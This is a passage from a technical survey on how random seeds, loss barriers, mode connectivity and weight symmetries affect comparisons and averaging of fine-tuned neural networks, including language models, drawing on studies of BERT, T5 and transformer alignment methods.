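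Kwok and colleagues trained a network for some time, copied it, disturbed the copy, and then trained both on identical batches. Early in training, changing one weight was enough to produce a loss barrier between the two final models. This effect faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized ones did. But stability varied greatly between fine-tuning tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Fine-tuning runs with different seeds can therefore still end up in separate basins.

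Summers and Dinneen found no such early sensitive period. They trained runs identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let them differ, yet the final accuracies varied almost as much as if the runs had differed from the start. However, Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once and looked for a loss barrier, while Summers and Dinneen introduced new randomness at every later step and measured accuracy. Runs can differ in accuracy, and in their individual answers, without a loss barrier between them.

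### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

If pretraining amplifies small differences more than fine-tuning does, the base model should matter more than the fine-tuning seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three models with a billion weights that differed only in pretraining seed. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same post-training (instruction and preference training that included safety examples) with two different data orders. They recorded how often each finished model refused each of about 3,200 requests and correlated these refusal profiles between models, correcting for sampling noise.

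Two models with the same base and different post-training seeds had an average correlation of 0.984. With different pretraining seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811, and changing the pretraining dataset as well lowered it only to 0.779. The dataset had a larger effect on the overall refusal rate, where it accounted for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed, all with wide intervals. A study of average rates may therefore find a strong effect of the data, while a study of individual answers finds mostly an effect of the run.

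Repeating the pretraining seed did not reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models again with the same starting weights and data order. In short test runs, the weights of such repeats differed by a few millionths of their size after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of the full run, the new weights had a cosine of 0.110 with the originals, compared with 0.0004 for models with different seeds. Some of this similarity may come from the shared starting weights. The distance between the two models was 94% of the distance between models with different seeds. A second repeat, on the same hardware as the first, ended nearly that far from the first. When the researchers post-trained the original and the two repeats, refusal profiles correlated at 0.844, only a little above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same dataset.

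Post-training was much more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it from the same base with the same seed, the distance between the two models' weights was 6.40, compared with 34.3 for a new post-training seed. Rounding moved the weights about 19% as far as a new seed did. When they repeated only the preference training of a different model, the figure was 55% (1.67 against about 3.05). These percentages are rough because each comes from one repeated run. Still, they show that the CIFAR-10 result, where rounding produced as much spread as a new seed, does not carry over to distances between the weights of fine-tuned models.

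*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) compares the two kinds of seed on a task that is hard to generalize. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples combined cities from both groups. The models' pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

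To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each with different data orders. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the scores. This is higher than it would be for a typical set of models, because they had picked the seven to cover the range from bad to good. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning runs each, the share was 73.6%. The fine-tuning seed still mattered for some models. One borderline model's scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, so a single fine-tuning run could have made it look like a failure or a success.

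The base model also affects the size of the weight difference. Across 276 of these models, those whose weights moved further during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse (correlation −0.40). From the input layer to the fifth of six layers, the models that generalized well changed 5% to 15% less than typical ones. Two weight differences from the same recipe can therefore differ in size because of the pretraining run, even when the fine-tuning data is the same.

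The fine-tuning seed can matter more than the pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues cite a study of BERT models by Zhong and colleagues (2021), in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on individual predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. Dodge and colleagues' failed runs also show that fine-tuning on a small dataset can be so unstable that the fine-tuning seed determines the outcome. How much of the variance comes from each seed depends on the task, the fine-tuning recipe and the measure.

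### Which seeds a study must vary

Some claims are about a single checkpoint, for example that a certain layer of a released model is necessary for its refusals. A researcher can test such a claim by editing that checkpoint, without retraining the model with new seeds.

Testing whether a recipe produces some feature in a given base model requires several fine-tuning runs, which should vary every random choice in the recipe at once. Varying only the data order may give a realistic spread in scores, but the effects of anything held fixed recur in every run and end up in the estimate of what the runs share. Dodge and colleagues found one set of starting values that ranked first on two of their datasets, second on another and third on the last. If they had used it in every run, its benefit would have looked like a property of the recipe.

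Estimating run-to-run noise requires runs with different seeds. Repeats with the same seed measure the effect of rounding, but in Chang and colleagues' full post-training they were less than a fifth as far apart as runs with different seeds. An experimenter who used same-seed repeats to estimate noise would mistake many chance differences for real ones.

To attribute an outcome to the data order or the starting weights, a study needs a crossed grid like Dodge and colleagues', preferably with repeats of each combination. Yang and Park crossed the starting weights and data orders of ten pretraining runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. They take this as evidence that the outcome depends on the combination. But they trained each combination only once, so rounding could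 also have contributed.

For a claim about what a dataset or a training method does to models in general, the study has to vary the pretraining run. More fine-tuning runs from one base cannot replace this. In Yang and Park's random sample, the standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds. With ten fine-tuning runs from one base model, the standard error of the average score is

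√(0.036² + 0.021²/10) ≈ 0.037

With one fine-tuning run from each of ten base models, it is

√((0.036² + 0.021²)/10) ≈ 0.013

Both designs need ten fine-tuning runs, but the second is almost three times as precise about the population of models.

Few researchers can pretrain ten language models, but some suites are public. Yang and Park used ten seeds each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, which has three seeds for each of 25 datasets. Weights from different pretraining seeds are almost perpendicular, so a low cosine between fine-tuning updates from two such bases is weak evidence about whether the same behaviour recurred. A study can instead compare how the updates change the models' answers. If only one pretraining run exists, as with most large models, the study should limit its claim to that base model.

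## Mode connectivity: what a low-loss path between two models shows

Two fine-tuning runs from one base model can produce models that behave alike but are far apart in weight space. Before averaging their weight differences, researchers can measure the loss at points between the two models. A "mode" here is a trained set of weights with low loss. Two models are mode connected if a continuous path through weight space joins them and the loss stays low all along it. They are linearly mode connected if the straight line between them is such a path.

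The points on the straight line are weighted averages of the two models:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

where α runs from 0 to 1. If both models started from the same base, this is the same as

θ_α = θ_base + (1 − α)Δ₁ + αΔ₂

The midpoint is therefore the base model plus the average of the two weight differences. Splitting each weight difference into its shared and run-specific parts gives

θ_α = θ_base + μ + (1 − α)ε₁ + αε₂

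The shared part μ is the same at every point on the path, and only the mixture of run-specific parts changes. If those parts lie along flat directions, the loss stays level. A rise in the middle means that mixing the run-specific parts increases the loss.

### Measuring the barrier

The loss barrier is the greatest height of the loss above the weighted average of its end values:

B = max over α of [L(θ_α) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂)]

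Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the plain average of the two end values instead. The two versions agree when the end values are equal. But if the ends have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises evenly between them, the formula above gives 0, while subtracting the average gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though the path has no hump.

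B can also miss a hump. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. No point lies above the ends, so B is 0, but there is a rise between the two dips. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

CG = max over β and γ of B(θ_β, θ_γ)

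In the example, the stretch between the dips has a barrier of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

The same study defines a basin as a region where the loss of any weighted average of models is at most a tolerance τ above the same weighted average of their losses. This covers averages of any number of models, so checking pairs is not enough. On planes through three fine-tuned models, Juneja and colleagues found higher loss in the centre even where the models were well connected in pairs. Anyone who averages ten runs should therefore measure the loss of the average itself.

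A barrier also says something about curvature. If the Hessian H were constant along the line, then with d = θ₂ − θ₁

L(θ_α) = (1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂) − ½α(1 − α)dᵀHd

and a barrier would require dᵀHd to be negative. Real losses do not have constant curvature, but they too can rise above the weighted average only if they curve downwards somewhere on the line. Near a trained model, the loss is usually flat or curves upwards. The curvature-weighted distance between two runs, computed at one of them, can therefore miss a barrier further along.

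Researchers evaluate a limited number of points on the line between two models. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values of α and treated a rise in error of less than two percentage points as noise. Juneja and colleagues used steps of 0.1 and a random sample of 512 examples, the same ones for every model on a line. If each point had its own examples, a hard sample at one point could look like a hump. Even with shared examples, taking the maximum of several noisy values biases the barrier upwards, so the measurement is worth repeating with a new sample.

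Whether a barrier appears can depend on the data used to measure it. For the two largest networks that Frankle and colleagues tested, barriers were slightly higher on training images than on test images. In one of these networks, the barrier on test images disappeared when the runs shared enough early training, but the barrier on training images remained at every amount of shared training the researchers tried.

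Lower loss usually, but not always, comes with higher accuracy. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that drops in performance generally coincided with loss barriers. Juneja and colleagues found stretches of the path where the loss fell without a consistent gain in accuracy. The loss can also change when a model's confidence changes but its answers don't. Loss and accuracy are computed from the same model outputs, so a study can report both with almost no extra computation.

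### Curved paths and straight lines

Research on mode connectivity began with curves. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined independently trained networks by simple low-loss curves, and Draxler and colleagues found such paths in the same year. One common choice is a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(α) = (1 − α)²θ₁ + 2α(1 − α)θ_c + α²θ₂

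The two trained models stay fixed, and an optimizer moves the control point θ_c to lower the average loss along the curve.

Such curves seem to exist for most pairs of networks. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found curved paths between independently trained image generators and between small CLIP-style models. They moved one model towards the other a few layers at a time, retraining it after each move. Because this method searches for a low-loss path, finding one is little evidence of how similar the two models are.

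The straight line has no adjustable point, so it is a stricter test. Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. With k = 0, the copies started from identical random weights, but for every network they tested except the smallest, the error on the line between the finished copies still rose to the level of random guessing.

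The barrier disappeared once the copies shared enough of the beginning of training. This was the first 3% for ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one trained on ImageNet. A later split also leaves the copies less time to move apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers did not change.

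### Why a shared base model usually has the same effect

Fine-tuning runs from one base model share a long period of pretraining, so they should also end up linearly connected. The comparison is imperfect because the copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiment continued with the same task, while fine-tuning usually changes it. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tested fine-tuning directly in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs on chest X-rays, clip art, quick drawings and other photographs. They saw no barrier between two fine-tuned models. Models trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers, even when both runs started from the same random weights.

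The fine-tuned models were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two models trained from random weights. On chest X-rays the difference was much smaller (200 compared with 255), so distance alone seems unlikely to explain why only the models trained from random weights had a barrier.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons to expect straight low-loss lines between fine-tuned language models: they share a long training history, and they have more weights than they need. It adds that this does not guarantee a safe merge.

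Qin and colleagues found good linear connectivity in T5, a text-to-text language model. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to answer questions about news articles. Pairs of runs stayed connected with different data orders, with different random noise added to the pretrained weights, and after as many as 50,000 steps. Two runs trained on separate halves of the sentence data were also connected, so the connection did not depend on memorizing the same examples. But when they froze the model and trained only small modules inserted into it, runs with different random starting values had a barrier on the straight line between them.

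### Separate basins from one BERT model

Juneja and colleagues found the main exception. They studied fine-tunes of one 12-layer BERT model on three tasks: 100 runs on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), 100 on QQP (whether two questions ask the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The MNLI runs came from an earlier study by McCoy and colleagues. The MNLI and QQP runs differed in data order and in the starting values of the new final layer, both set by the seed, while the CoLA runs differed only in data order.

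A model can do well on MNLI by taking shortcuts, such as answering "follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This shortcut fails on the pair "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The HANS diagnostic set collects sentence pairs on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected along straight lines, but the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose midway between models from different groups. They then grouped all 100 models, using the convexity gap between each pair as the distance. On a smaller sample of 256 examples, a model's position in this grouping had an absolute correlation of 0.65 with its HANS accuracy, compared with 0.49 when the distance was the plain loss barrier. The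 sharpness of the loss around a model was a poor predictor of HANS accuracy.

The models fell into two groups on each task. In the table, F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, where 1 is perfect. The CoLA score is a correlation between the model's predictions and the correct labels.

| Task and test data | Larger basin | Smaller basin |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
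| MNLI models on word-overlap traps (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP models on questions with reordered words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, sentences from the same publications (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other publications (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the smaller basin held 12 models, all of which relied heavily on word overlap. Models in the larger basin tended to assume that any complete phrase in the first sentence must be true, a shortcut that requires some grasp of syntax. This shortcut fails on "If the judge resigned, the lawyer cheered", which does not imply "The judge resigned". The 12 word-overlap models did better on such pairs, probably because they had not learned to recognize phrases. No model in either basin had fully solved the task. Even the group that did better on word-overlap traps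 got only 30% of them right.

The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. On QQP, the basins differed more clearly on ordinary examples than on the diagnostic set, relative to the spread within the larger basin. Juneja and colleagues accept that reliance on word order may not describe that split correctly. On CoLA, the smaller "basin" was a single model, which did better than all the others on sentences from new publications.

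The split persisted with more training. Juneja and colleagues grouped the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning and found that models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger basin, while those well inside either basin moved closer to its centre. The shortcut a model ends up using may therefore be predictable early in fine-tuning.

A study with few seeds could easily miss a split like the one on MNLI. Three random runs from those 100 would all come from the larger basin 68% of the time. If 12% of runs end in the smaller basin, a researcher needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. The T5 results are compatible with a rare second basin, because Qin and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times. If T5 runs split in the same proportions as BERT's, there would be about a 50% chance that none of three random pairs included a model from each basin.

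The split also depended on the base model and the fine-tuning procedure. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. Its fine-tuned models did much better on the word-overlap traps and formed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were about as high as BERT's. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new final layer first and then the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong grouping disappeared. Training the final layer alone is a convex problem, so all the runs began full fine-tuning from about the same weights.

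Distance in weight space separated BERT's basins nearly as well as the convexity gap did, but this does not seem to hold generally. Kwok and colleagues perturbed fine-tuning runs of BERT and of OLMo, a larger language model, and found little or no correlation between the distance separating the final weights and the loss barrier between them. In small image networks trained from scratch, the correlation was strong.

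### Learning rates and misleading cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) deliberately set up a similar choice between shortcuts. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and its position indicated the correct category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box. Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on pictures without boxes and examined the straight line from the base model to the fine-tuned model, θ_base + λΔ, with λ between 0 and 1.

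Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate usually produced no barrier on pictures with boxes, and the fine-tuned model still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier and the model no longer relied on the box. There was also a barrier, even at a small learning rate, if the box had predicted the category perfectly during the original training. In that case, the base model had learned nothing about the photographs that fine-tuning could reuse.

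The fine-tuned models still depended on the box more than their accuracy on clean pictures suggested. One model was originally trained on pictures of which 60% had boxes, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean pictures at a medium learning rate. It classified 75.7% of clean pictures correctly, but only 23.6% of pictures with the box in a random position. When the photograph was replaced with an unrelated one and the box was kept, the model still gave the answer that matched the box 83.4% of the time.

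Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two models after accounting for symmetries of the weights, the models must respond to different features of the input. They prove this only for a simple network with one hidden layer. They also used the idea to design a training method that rewards a barrier between the new model and the old one. A second loss term pushes the average activations for each category to be the same with and without boxes. After this training, accuracy was 74.1% on clean pictures and 73.4% with random boxes. Both terms were necessary because the barrier term pushed the model away from its old mechanism but didn't determine which new one it would learn.

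A larger learning rate does not always produce barriers. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) tested pairs of networks trained with the same learning rate. Averaging improved accuracy more after training with larger learning rates, even compared with networks that were equally accurate before averaging, but above some learning rate merging failed. Kwok and colleagues lowered barriers between image networks by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training. Larger batches also lowered barriers, while weight decay and the Adam optimizer raised them. These studies differ in their starting points and in what they measure, so they do not give one rule for choosing a learning rate, but they are a good reason to keep the whole training recipe fixed when comparing seeds.

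### Optimizers and small gains near the ends

The optimizer can also affect which solutions are connected. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. In theory, AdamW limits the size of the largest single weight, while Muon limits how far a matrix can stretch any input. For networks with one hidden layer and enough hidden units, Zhang and colleagues proved that the solutions satisfying each limit form a connected set. The two sets may overlap or be separate. In a small example, they proved that every path from the AdamW solution to the Muon solution crosses a barrier.

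They also pretrained GPT-2 language models with both AdamW and Muon. Straight lines between the models crossed substantial loss barriers, but low-loss bent paths connected them, even across optimizers. Along a path between two AdamW models or two Muon models, the weight matrices kept the statistical profile typical of that optimizer. Between an AdamW model and a Muon model, the profile changed gradually. These were pretraining runs, so they do not show that fine-tunes of one base model would be separated in the same way. But a researcher who compares an AdamW fine-tune with a Muon fine-tune cannot attribute the difference between their updates to the data alone.

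Test accuracy can also rise slightly near the ends of the line between two networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 image classifiers at each of several widths and reordered the hidden units of one network in each pair to match the other. In the widest networks of their main test, moving 10% of the way towards the partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same fraction in a random direction had no effect, and moving towards the partner without reordering the units lowered accuracy slightly. The gain was about 1.5 points after the researchers removed 95% of the weights, which lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 74.6%.

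This peak is compatible with a barrier, since accuracy can rise near the ends of the path and still drop in the middle. A small gain from mixing in a little of another model is therefore weak evidence that the two can be averaged equally. To reliably detect both the gain and a barrier, a study has to test points near the ends and in the middle.

### What a barrier rules out

If the midpoint has a high loss, adding the plain average of the two weight differences to the base model produces a bad model. Averaging more runs does not necessarily help. With two runs from one basin and one from another, the mean lies a third of the way towards the run in the other basin and may belong to neither basin. The runs also no longer fit the assumption that run-specific parts point in unrelated directions, because runs in the same basin share part of their deviation from the overall mean. Cosines should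 therefore be higher within basins than between them. Jang and colleagues did not find this pattern in their 50 CLIP models, where the angle was almost the same for every pair.

A barrier is weaker evidence about behaviour, because two networks can compute exactly the same outputs with their hidden units in a different order and still have a barrier between them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports straight low-loss lines between independently trained models after correcting for this and other symmetries. Unit order is less likely to explain a barrier between runs that start from the same weights. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of such networks, and the barriers did not fall. Juneja and colleagues tried an alignment method on BERT and found the units already in matching order.

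The barriers between the RoBERTa models did not sort them into groups with different shortcuts. A barrier is a good reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but researchers still have to test the models to find one.

### What a flat line leaves open

A two-weight model shows why the absence of a barrier proves little. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only x₁, while model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only x₂. Every model on the straight line between them has weights that sum to 1, so they all give the same outputs on the training data and the barrier is zero.

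On the input (1, −1), where the correct output is 1, model A gives 1 and model B gives −1, so their squared errors are 0 and 4. The midpoint gives 0, with a squared error of 1, which is below the average of 2. The barrier is zero here too, even though the models give opposite answers. The difference shows only in the losses at the two ends, which the barrier formula subtracts, so a study that measures barriers on diagnostic data has to report those losses as well.

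Real models show the same problem. Models in the larger MNLI basin were well connected and almost equally accurate on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on word-overlap traps had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Kwok and colleagues found different internal activations in models with no barrier between them. Qin and colleagues joined a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI to one fine-tuned on ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task. The two models had clearly learned different things despite the smooth path between them, since performance on MNLI fell almost steadily along the line while performance on ANLI rose, and neither fell below its lower endpoint.

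Curved paths can hide differences between models even more than straight ones do. Juneja and colleagues found a curve between a model that relied on word overlap and a better one on which the loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed nearly constant, but the loss on HANS peaked. On the straight lines between such models, the loss peaked on ordinary examples but not on HANS. Testing on either dataset alone would have missed the peak on one of the paths.

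The points on a flat line may also respond differently to further training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured curvature along the line between networks that had shared early training. When they had shared enough of it, the curvature varied more than the loss did. The paper argues that random noise in training, combined with such changes in curvature, can keep a run in one part of a connected low-loss region.

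Measuring the behaviour itself along the line avoids relying on loss. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, did this for 18 language models. They trained one constant vector per layer, added to the model's activations, to make it answer in French, talk like a pirate or use bullet points, among other behaviours. They then took pairs of vectors trained for the same behaviour from different seeds and measured the behaviour at five points on the straight line between them. Over 369 lines, the weakest interior point kept a median of 100% of the behaviour that training had added. This held even for a model in which the cosine between the two seeds' vectors was only 0.13.

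In a related test with five rule-based behaviours, interpolating towards a random vector of equal size lost all of the gain, so the result was not simply due to flatness in every direction. The vectors in these tests are much smaller than full weight differences, so the result may not carry over to them. But it confirms that two solutions can point in quite different directions and still be mixed without losing the behaviour.

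### When runs can be compared

Averaging weight differences, or treating them as noisy copies of one shared change, is reasonable when the runs share a base model and recipe, no loss barrier appears between them, and their joint average also has a low loss. Both loss conditions should hold on data like the training set and on diagnostic data, and the runs should have similar scores on both. A sensible standard for "no barrier" is that the loss rises along the path by no more than it usually varies between new samples of test examples.

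The diagnostic data should contain inputs on which plausible shortcuts give different answers. For a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, these could include harmless questions with alarming words and dangerous ones in mild language. A model that responds to individual words and one that responds to intent may refuse the same training examples, but they will differ on these inputs.

If barriers divide the runs into groups, researchers can average within each group and report how many runs fell into it. They should compare groups by the models' answers. For edits that add a weight difference Δ scaled by λ, researchers should evaluate θ_base + λΔ at several values of λ, including any value above 1 that the edit will use, rather than test the line between two seeds.

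## Permutation alignment and other symmetries of the weights

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a large weight difference and a loss barrier between them. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then adds the two results. With input weights (1, −1) it computes

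relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

Swapping the two units changes the input weights to (−1, 1) but not the function. The cosine between the two sets of input weights is −1, the lowest possible value. Halfway between the two sets, both weights are 0, so the network outputs zero for every x. If the task is to compute |x| for the inputs 1 and −1, the average squared error is 0 for the original and swapped networks and 1 for the network halfway between them.

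Ordinary hidden layers have the same symmetry. Suppose a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix V. A permutation matrix P reorders the units through three replacements:

W → PW,  b → Pb,  V → VPᵀ

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming weights and biases, leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 such orderings. When training starts from random weights, the seed determines which ordering the run ends up with.

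### Matching units by their weights

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most trained networks would lie in a single basin if their units were in matching order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast ways to look for that order. Their weight-matching method leaves network A alone and reorders network B to bring the two as close together as possible:

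minimize ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖² over all reorderings π

Reordering does not change the length of θ_B, so this is the same as maximizing the inner product of θ_A and π(θ_B).

The layers depend on each other, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so they solve one layer at a time:

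1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and keep the order of the other layers fixed. Score every unit i of A against every unit j of B by adding the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights.
3. Pair each unit of A with a different unit of B so that the total score is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.
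4. Reorder B's units accordingly, move on to another layer, and repeat until a pass through all the layers changes nothing.

In the two-unit example, every outgoing weight is 1. A's first unit scores 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0 with B's first unit and 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 with B's second. A's second unit scores 2 with B's first unit and 0 with B's second. Keeping the order gives a total of 0 and swapping gives 4, so the algorithm swaps the units and the distance between the networks falls to zero.

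No step lowers the inner product, and the procedure always stops, but the order it finds may not be the best one. When Ainsworth and colleagues scrambled a network with a known permutation, the algorithm recovered the permutation exactly in three or four passes, but this case is easy because a perfect match exists. For ResNet-50, matching took 33 seconds and needed no data.

The paper also tested two methods that use data. One pairs units with similar activations on the same inputs. The other searches for the order of units that gives the midpoint between the two networks a low loss. It produced the best matches but took far more computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier at the standard width but removed it in much wider versions. Between two ResNet-50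 models trained on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

There are so many possible orders of the units that failing to find a low-loss line doesn't prove that none exists. Matching also failed early in training, at some learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries. Batch normalization rescales activations by stored averages, which must be recomputed after a merge. Group normalization assigns units to groups by position, so reordering them can change the function.

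A barrier can also remain because two networks perform the same steps in a different order. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks to identify points with a negative first coordinate and a positive second one. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while the other checks them in the reverse order. Both classify every point correctly, but none of the four possible reorderings of the hidden units removes the barrier.

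### The symmetries of transformers

Transformers have symmetries besides permutations of their units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes where they arise.

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to that vector. Half of the layers are feed-forward layers, where reordering the hidden units doesn't change the output, as in any other network. The others are attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each attention layer adds up the results of several parallel heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the output either.

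Inside a head, one pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K, determines how much attention each token pays to the others. Another pair, W_V and W_O, determines what information moves. Only the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O affect the output. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the first product unchanged:

W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K produces a large weight difference but leaves the function unchanged. Low-rank adapters have a similar freedom because they are also products of two matrices. A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing the products instead of the individual matrices.

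The residual stream also allows rotations. Before each layer, many transformers divide the stream by its root-mean-square size (RMSNorm). A rotation does not change a vector's length, so the stream can be rotated if every matrix that writes to it or reads from it is rotated to match. LayerNorm, an older normalization, also subtracts the mean, but the neighbouring matrices can absorb that step. All layers share the stream, so the same rotation must apply throughout the model.

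Theus and colleagues adapted weight matching to these symmetries. They compare heads using the two products and find the rotation with a standard formula. Their "learned matching" starts from this result and adjusts the reorderings and the rotation by gradient descent to lower the training loss of models near the midpoint. They tested pairs of small vision transformers and a pair of six-layer GPT-2-style language models, all trained from different random weights. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

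| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching searches for a low barrier, so finding one is weaker evidence than it would be for a method that doesn't use the loss. The rotation alone has 32,640 adjustable numbers in the smaller vision models. But the search cannot retrain the second model, because every allowed change preserves its function. When the search started from the weight-matched position, the barrier between vision models disappeared within one or two passes through the data, whereas without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes. Learned matching made only small corrections to the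 weight-matched rotation and hardly changed the order of heads and units, so most of the match could be found from the weights alone.

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a gate scores several subnetworks, called experts, on each input and combines their outputs according to the scores. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that, apart from special cases, the only symmetries of such a gate are reordering the experts and adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights. Adding the vector shifts all the scores equally, which has no effect because only the differences between scores matter. Tran, Bui and colleagues also found low-loss lines between independently trained models after matching their experts.

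The common shift can matter even for two fine-tunes of one base model. The loss does not change along this direction, so the gradient has no component along it and plain gradient descent never moves that way. Adam scales the step for each weight separately and can therefore drift along it. Subtracting the average over experts from each expert's gate weights before comparing the models removes the shift.

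### Which comparisons need alignment

For two fine-tunes of one base model, the best reordering should usually leave every unit in place, because fine-tuning moves the weights too little to make units trade places. Two unrelated units have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, so if the vectors are equally long, fine-tuning would have to move each by about 1.4 times its length to swap them. In the released models that Altaf measured, whole updates were 1% to 13% of the size of the weights.

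Noise can cause weight matching to swap units with very small or nearly identical weights, but these swaps have little effect on the comparison. A researcher can run weight matching once and report how many units move. If many units with substantial weights move, the models may not share the base model listed in their documentation.

Models pretrained from different random weights need alignment. Their weights are almost perpendicular, so an entry in one model has no particular relation to the entry in the same place in the other. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's, or adding a task vector from one to the other, therefore combines numbers that belong to different units.

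To compare two weight differences, a researcher should find the reordering that aligns the two base models, then apply it to both the base and the weight difference of one model. Fitting the reordering to the weight differences themselves could create the similarity that the comparison is supposed to test.

### Moving a task vector to a new release

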